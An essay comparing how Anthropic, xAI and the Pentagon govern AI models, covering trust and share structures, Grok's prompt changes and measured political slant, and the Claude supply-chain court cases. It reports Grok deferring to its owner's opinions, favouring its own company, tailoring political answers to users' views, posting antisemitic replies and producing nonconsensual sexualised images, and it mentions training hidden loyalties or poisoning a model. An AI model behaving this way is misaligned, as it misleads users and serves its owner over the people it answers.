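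Choosing directors depends more on judging people than on understanding AI models, so a former central banker may do it well. But trustees also have to notice when the directors they chose are failing, which requires either technical knowledge or someone who will tell them.

The trustees' right to information is fairly narrow. Their Class T share entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentions no right to see a model's test results or the board's papers. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger here, because the chair of its safety committee must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive.

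When Anthropic appointed Bernanke, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Trustees also advise the company, so its executives presumably brief them, but a trustee who relies on briefings learns mostly what the executives choose to report. The trustees are a step further from the executives' proposals than Aghion and Tirole's uninformed board, which hears proposals directly from the executive.

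### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would have to change the rules that give the trust its power, because the Class F share carries no ordinary vote on the trust's four directors.

In 2023 Anthropic called the Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment. From the start, it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats on the board.

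Longterm Wiki's summary of the company's charter before the listing gives two alternative thresholds from late 2025. One required the support of holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other 85% of all voting power. The founders' stakes are nearly equal, so five of the seven would have fallen just short of 75%, and meeting the first threshold would have taken at least six.

The final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the Class T share, so these thresholds may have changed. The 85% figure is still a useful test of how the listing affected the balance of power:

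- If the Class F share counts towards the threshold, the founders start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 points, about three-fifths of all the votes they do not hold.
- If only Class A shares count, the founders have 22.4%. The other shareholders have 77.6% and need at least three founders to join them.

In both cases, outside investors need the support of some founders to abolish the trust, and the founders cannot abolish it alone. Amazon and Google could not supply the missing votes because their Class N shares normally carry no voting rights.

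The Class E shares are the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading. They give employees no money and no general vote, so Anthropic must have created them for votes on special decisions, most likely changes to the trust. The cover of the prospectus does not list the matters on which Class E can vote, but Mowshowitz read the full document closely and is probably right. How much protection the trust has left would then depend on the size of the employee majority required, since half of the employees would be far easier to persuade than 85%.

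OpenAI's employees overruled the board by threatening to leave, which put the whole company at risk. With a formal vote, Anthropic's employees could side with the founders against the trust without threatening to leave. They could also refuse to side with the founders, which would protect the trust if the founders needed their votes. Their choice would depend largely on whether they saw the dispute as being about safety or about the value of their shares.

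### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose that tests show a new Claude model could help people do serious harm, and that Dario Amodei wants to release it anyway.

The board could order Dario Amodei to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refused. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The full board needs four of its seven votes to make a decision. Both Amodeis are directors, and Daniela might well side with her brother, so four of the other five directors would probably have to agree.

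If the directors hesitated, the trustees could not stop the release themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit finds no direct power to dismiss the chief executive in the 2026 prospectus. Three trustees would have to remove the reluctant directors among the trust's four, elect replacements, and wait for the new board to meet and vote, and a company can release a model in less time than that. The trustees would also need to hear about the test results beforehand, and there might be no public announcement to alert them if Anthropic used the model only internally.

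In this dispute, the founders' jobs would matter more than their 50.1%, which would be of little use because shareholders do not vote on releases. Brown is in charge of computing power, Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect, and Olah leads research on how the models work inside. If several of them refused to go along with the release, Amodei would find it very hard to proceed. If all of them backed him, the board would be in a position similar to that of OpenAI's board in November 2023, with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive whom the people running the company want to keep.

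Ordinary shareholders could do very little. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that their votes generally cannot affect the outcome. People who own no shares have even fewer options. In a 2023 announcement, Anthropic said that under corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The announcement gives no public official a role like that of the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's restructuring. In Bovens's terms, the directors are accountable to the trust, which can remove them, but the announcement describes no outside forum to which the trustees are accountable. A government could still intervene under its general powers.

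### Protection from investors, and its price

Anthropic's case for this design rests on externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction to people outside it. Unlike a customer, someone harmed by a stranger's misuse of Claude has no chance to negotiate terms with Anthropic. Ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, who bear only part of that harm. Anthropic argued in 2023 that trustees without a financial stake could ensure that its leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday commercial decisions.

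The founders' share offers a similar protection, because investors who want faster releases cannot vote out the founders' three directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Anthropic spreads its votes among seven people, while SpaceX concentrates its votes in Elon Musk. Anthropic has told investors that its structure may lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares.

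But only the trustees lack a financial stake. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion reported by Reuters, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $20 billion, or about $4 billion after giving away the 80% each has pledged. Directors can hold shares too. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director and co-founder of Netflix, had 9,410 shares before the listing, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. None of this proves that money guides their decisions, but the trustees' lack of a financial stake does not guarantee that the directors will be disinterested.

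A group of corporate governance scholars worries that overseers like the trustees might do too much as well as too little. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* presents their argument, which starts from Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought the sales conflicted with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors' decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

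The scholars see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis. They think it explains why Anthropic let a supermajority of investors dismiss the trust's overseers, a provision they call a "kill switch". Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but do not think it resolves the conflict between profit and mission.

Their paper predates the listing, which has probably changed who has the power to restrain the trust. If the threshold for using that power is still anywhere near 85%, investors cannot reach it without some of the founders. The founders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, would then decide whether anyone can restrain the trust if it becomes overzealous.

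Nobody outside Anthropic can remove a trustee or a founder who performs badly. For the public, this matters more than the common complaint that Anthropic's public shareholders have little say. Having little say disadvantages investors, but buyers of Class A stock want a return, and giving them more votes would probably increase the pressure to release models quickly.

### Money, a resignation and a delay

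In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, compared AI developers' structures and found that they all yield to financial interest. Lévesque attributes this to the companies' need to keep raising capital. The finding fits much of what OpenAI has done since 2019, but such comparisons have two weaknesses. The companies compete for the same customers and chips, so market pressure may make them behave alike whatever their legal form. Outsiders also see the products that companies launch more easily than the ones they quietly drop, so they are more likely to miss cases where a company put its mission ahead of profit.

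Anthropic's accounts support the institute's conclusion, though not quite for Lévesque's reason. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it did not urgently need new investors, but it did need revenue. An amendment to the prospectus on 2 November disclosed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. At $16.8 billion a quarter, its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would need more than 13 years to take in that much. The Class T and Class F shares protect the company's leaders from shareholders, but not from suppliers who expect payment. Even trustees with no stake in Anthropic would have to consider whether a long pause could bankrupt it.

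Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that some Anthropic staff doubt the company can resist this pressure. One resignation does not show that the trust failed, and Coxon, a pretraining researcher, may have known little about what the trustees discuss. But Coxon had seen the work of both OpenAI and Anthropic firsthand.

The resignation also points to a gap in the design. Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes no channel for worried employees to reach the trustees, although employees are the most likely to know what the executives have left out. An employee who resigns presumably also loses any Class E vote. If the most worried people leave, those who remain to vote on the trust's future will tend to be more comfortable with the company's direction.

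Anthropic's decision in late November 2026 to delay training its next model is evidence on the other side. It came within two weeks of the listing, when a company would normally want to reassure its new shareholders, and those shareholders had no vote to oppose it. The founders' share was supposed to make such a decision possible. Unless Anthropic expected its competitors to slow down too, the delay is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's conclusion in October that the company would not slow down on its own. By then, Dario Amodei was calling for a law to slow all frontier developers.

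The delay is weaker evidence of the trust's power. The trustees cannot order a pause in training, and a chief executive who favours a slower pace could have chosen to pause without any pressure from them. The length of the delay also matters, since a few weeks would do Anthropic little harm. It would be a stronger test of the trust's power if Amodei wanted to resume training and the directors elected by the trust did not.

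## xAI: one owner and the answers Grok gives

Elon Musk can appoint every director of the company that makes the chatbot Grok without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have to act together and choose only a minority of their company's board.

xAI launched Grok in 2023, and Musk has promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considers too "woke". It has its own app and an account on the social network X, formerly Twitter, where users call it into public conversations. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies.

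### Musk's votes

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, a record for a US listing according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He is also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer.

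Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board and that Musk owns around 94% of that class. He can also elect the other directors as long as he holds most of the combined vote. His Class B shares alone carry 81.1% of all votes, so the whole class must carry about 86.3%. He owns roughly 42% of the company's shares.

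Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX is exempt because one shareholder controls it, and that only its audit committee has to be independent. SpaceX may still appoint independent directors, as Meta, which also has a controlling shareholder, has done.

Suing is also hard for shareholders. SpaceX uses a Texas rule that bars lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Its investors must also take disputes to arbitration and cannot combine them into class actions. At Tesla, Musk's car company, an investor with nine shares persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, though a higher court later restored it. Musk has enough control of SpaceX to prevent his own removal. In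 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

### How an owner can change a chatbot's answers

A developer can change a chatbot's answers through training as well as by rewriting the system prompt. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. The developer writes the ranking guidelines, so it has to decide, for example, what a good answer about abortion looks like. Training could also give a model a hidden loyalty to one person, a danger that matters most in scenarios where someone uses AI to attempt a coup.

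A developer can also influence which sources the chatbot uses. Grok searches the web and X before it answers many questions, so an instruction to distrust newspapers changes the information it bases its answers on.

Outsiders can read a system prompt if the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it on request. They can see some of an answer's sources in its links. They can observe training only through its effects. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

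In February 2025, X users discovered that xAI's prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or filtered its output.

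### The episodes of 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. It raised the subject even in response to a picture of a dog or a question about a baseball player. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the replies the same day, and other news outlets soon confirmed them.

xAI's explanation came the following night. Someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, it said, and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that the change had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter reviews, a round-the-clock monitoring team and the publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for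 sharing code. Gizmodo called the culprit's identity "a real mystery".

If xAI's account is true, an employee with no right to make the change effectively controlled Grok's answers for a day. Concentrated ownership does not prevent that, and may make it easier if staff try to guess what the owner wants. If the account is false and somebody senior approved the change, nobody outside the company could have shown it.

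The July episode began with changes to Grok that Musk had announced. He had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and by early July its instructions were to assume that media sources were biased and to give "politically incorrect" answers. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users had noticed a shift to the right. That day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

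xAI traced the replies to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had brought back a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines xAI blamed. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The company apologised, removed the code and published a new prompt. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Poland complained to the European Commission about insults to its politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, according to Maginative (2025).

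Nothing suggests that Musk wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An owner can push a model in a political direction without being able to control how far it goes. Even so, a week after the posts, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

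Grok 4 came out that same week, and users soon found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. Willison's *Grok* (2025) describes a similar result on the first attempt. Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". When he asked whom "one" should support, it ran ordinary searches and set out both sides in a table.

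Nobody seems to have ordered this behaviour. The prompt did not mention Musk, and Willison guessed that the model had reasoned from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and said that a fix to the model itself was coming. So a model can defer to its owner without being instructed to, and a company that wanted deference could leave the behaviour uncorrected.

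### Measurements of Grok's slant

Some of xAI's changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

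The New York Times tested how much such changes affected Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive prompts that xAI had used between May and July 2025. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

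That comparison is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift. Together with Musk's public promises, it also suggests that xAI meant to move at least some answers to the right. Other answers moved left, which suggests that xAI could not control the prompts' effects very precisely.

By 2026 the slant may have become part of the model itself. In July Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots, including Grok 4.3. In each, a simulated user chatted about a topic and revealed a randomly assigned view of it, then asked for the chatbot's opinion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies. The abortion scale ran from 0 (it should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should be legal in all cases).

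Grok declined to take a side on abortion in 85% of its answers. When it did take a side, it agreed with strongly conservative users (an average score of 0.07) but gave strongly liberal users answers near the middle of the scale (4.05). On climate change, where 10 was the scientific consensus, Grok scored 9.64 with users it knew nothing about and 6.78 with strong sceptics. The scores of four of the other five chatbots hardly changed. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

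Timoneda had put the same abortion script to the older Grok 3 in February. Grok 3 agreed with both sides. When it answered, its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals. With refusals counted as neutral, the overall average fell only from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a simple bias score would have missed the change.

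Timoneda used Grok through xAI's developer interface, which in 2025 did not include the political prompts used on X. If that was still true, training probably explains the difference between the two versions. Timoneda stresses that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the difference or it was a side effect of other training decisions. The abortion scores for Grok 4.3 are also based on only 122 answers in which it took a side.

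Other developers' models also treat users unequally. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a side in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and almost none of its answers to anyone else. Both companies say they aim for neutrality. Every developer must decide when its model should answer, refuse or disagree, and Chinese developers must also follow state content rules.

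How a chatbot treats its own maker is a more direct test of whom it serves. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. AI judges rated how favourable each response was. The paper then estimated how much more favourably a model responded to stories about its own company, after allowing for some models being more positive in general and some stories being more damaging. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means the most possible.

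| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |

Finke and Casper found no significant favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one response to a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's views, Grok 4.3 advised the user that no changes were needed because xAI had been open and quick to respond. The researchers could not determine what caused the favouritism. A company might train it in deliberately, or produce it by accident through training data that its employees wrote. xAI's score is about four times OpenAI's, but it does not prove that Musk ordered the favouritism, since four companies' models show it.

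Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models, including Grok, judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government, and all four rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grokipedia favoured economically right-wing politicians and was harsher on socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that Grokipedia's entries on US and British legislators tended to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's.

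Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found that Grokipedia's slant varied with the politician. They compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 US politicians, using a classifier, a program that sorts text, to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. In their February sample, Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Grokipedia shifted the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left, as if the model wrote about each politician the way their supporters would.

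They also checked whether the biographies reflected Musk's own political interests. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his campaign group had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172 on their scale, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money, and the difference was not significant. This is some of the better evidence against the idea that Musk uses xAI's products to help particular candidates. However, the sample is too small to exclude a modest effect, and the classifier cannot always distinguish support for a position from a description of it.

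### Musk's defence

Musk says the internet has far more left-wing than right-wing writing, which would tilt any model trained on it. He has a point about the tilt. Timoneda cites one audit that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. In another study, however, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums. Musk has also shared research that puts Grok closer to the centre than its rivals.

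If most chatbots lean left, one that leans right gives people more choice, as a conservative newspaper does, but readers usually know a newspaper's politics, while xAI describes Grok as politically neutral. A chatbot can also give each user a different answer in private, so a liberal and a conservative may never find out that Grok treated them differently. A general lean in online text also doesn't justify shielding Musk from criticism, as Grok's prompt did in February 2025.

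xAI made a real concession by publishing Grok's prompts. They gave Willison a record of the line xAI added about Musk, and *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's prompt as the baseline for an audit of ideological steering. Journalists can compare versions and ask who wanted a change.

But users could already partly see the prompt, because Grok would repeat it when asked. Publishing it discloses nothing about training, and the fault in July 2025 came from code that inserted extra instructions, which a published prompt file need not include. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when Grok 4 came out, xAI had not released system cards, the technical documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic routinely describe a model's training and tests. Publication is also voluntary, and readers cannot make xAI change or explain the prompts.

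### Regulators and Grok's images

Governments did act over Grok's images. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok produced these images on a large scale and posted them in public replies. Most of the people shown were women who had not consented, and some were children.

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who also supervises OpenAI's restructuring, announced an investigation on 14 January. He then ordered xAI to stop, citing state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business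 practices. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

X gave way within days, saying on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Weeks later, reporters could still get some of these images from Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X promised safeguards, and Britain brought into force a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

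This was much stronger accountability than xAI has ever faced for Grok's political answers, mainly because the images broke existing laws, which slanted answers generally do not. Timoneda notes that the EU's AI Act deals with transparency and systemic risk, not political content. A regulator with power over a chatbot's politics could also impose its own slant. Even for images, the law had gaps. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the pictures, but said the UK's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok app created them.

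The penalties are also small for a company of this size. SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI and X, was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Even if Ofcom could count all of that revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $1.9 billion, roughly a thousandth of SpaceX's value at its listing. Musk would still choose the board after such a fine.

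## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits on military use

Governments buy AI models as well as regulate them, and a customer as large as the US military can try to dictate a developer's terms. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the department's motives.

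### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer. The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

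Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the usage policy was purely a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough, a problem that a better model might solve. He repeatedly offered to help the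 department move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

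Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a social media post that called the company "radical left" and "woke". Agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department, in his own post, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

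The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal designations the next day, under two statutes, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What a designation does to other customers

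A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a company's products from its information systems, whether the company sells them directly or they are part of another supplier's product. Unlike the loss of a contract, a designation also stops the company from selling to the agency's other suppliers, at least for the work it covers.

This mattered far more to Anthropic than the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of the company's 2026 revenue. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is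 not a defence agency. These figures come from Anthropic, but the government offered no evidence against its revenue estimate.

The ban applies to contractors through a standard clause that forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this lets a firm keep accounting software that runs on Claude, or a tool that its military and civilian teams share. Some firms may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question. Others had already certified that they did not use Claude and rebuilt their internal tools around other models, according to Mondaq. A decision about military systems can therefore reduce a supplier's civilian sales, even though the law does not restrict them.

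Hegseth's post went further than either statute allowed. The government's lawyers conceded in court that he had no authority to forbid all commercial activity with Anthropic, though he never withdrew the order.

### "An adversary" and "any person"

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and small differences in wording between the underlying statutes proved decisive.

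| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Covered information technology at any federal agency |
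| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless national security is urgent |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Both statutes also require the official to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, and tells the customer so, is hard to call an adversary who subverts a system, but it might still be a person who manipulates a product. Neither designation could support Trump's order to every agency. As Lawfare explains, § 3252 covers only Defense Department purchases, so a government-wide ban needed separate legal authority.

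### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, without a trial. She found first that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a public matter, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

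Most of the evidence came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years, praised Claude throughout, and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

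The government replied that it acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term. Lin did not accept this, partly because the department now said it would have feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. In her view, Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the term. This is one of the weaker parts of her reasoning, since Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it agreed.

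Her findings about the technology are stronger. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A new version must first pass the department's own tests. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But any developer could do that, and Lin found Claude no riskier than other "black box" models. She also held that § 3252 concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

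The procedure was also poor. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Hegseth was supposed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation. In Bovens's terms, those committees were a forum that could have questioned the decision, but they had little information to do so with. The memo and the emails became public only because Anthropic sued.

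Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The court had refused in April to suspend the designation. In that earlier ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war.

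Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Because training shapes how a model works, the majority held that a developer who trains in restrictions "manipulates" the product in the ordinary sense of the word. The majority did not think § 4713 required a bad motive, because it concerns what a supplier does to a product rather than why. In § 3252, the words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no such motive under that section.

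The remaining question was whether the department had reasonable grounds for concern. Katsas pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users, and to a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he wrote that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

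These incidents look minor in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while speaking to a software vendor. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. But the majority deferred to the department's judgement of the risk, without needing proof that Claude would fail in combat.

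The majority took the same approach to the other claims. It let the department make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It accepted a hearing after the ban because the matter was urgent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. On free speech, the majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the ban, since the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating. That conclusion contradicts Lin's finding about the officials' motives.

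Judge Karen Henderson dissented, relying on a common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier might do without malice, so the wording does not settle whether her reading is correct. Her argument about the consequences is harder to answer. She wrote that a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

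Several lawyers share that concern. National Law Review suggests that a software company could now count as a risk if it can cut off customers who do not pay, because it might "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm could also count as a risk if it will not send its staff into a war zone without protection.

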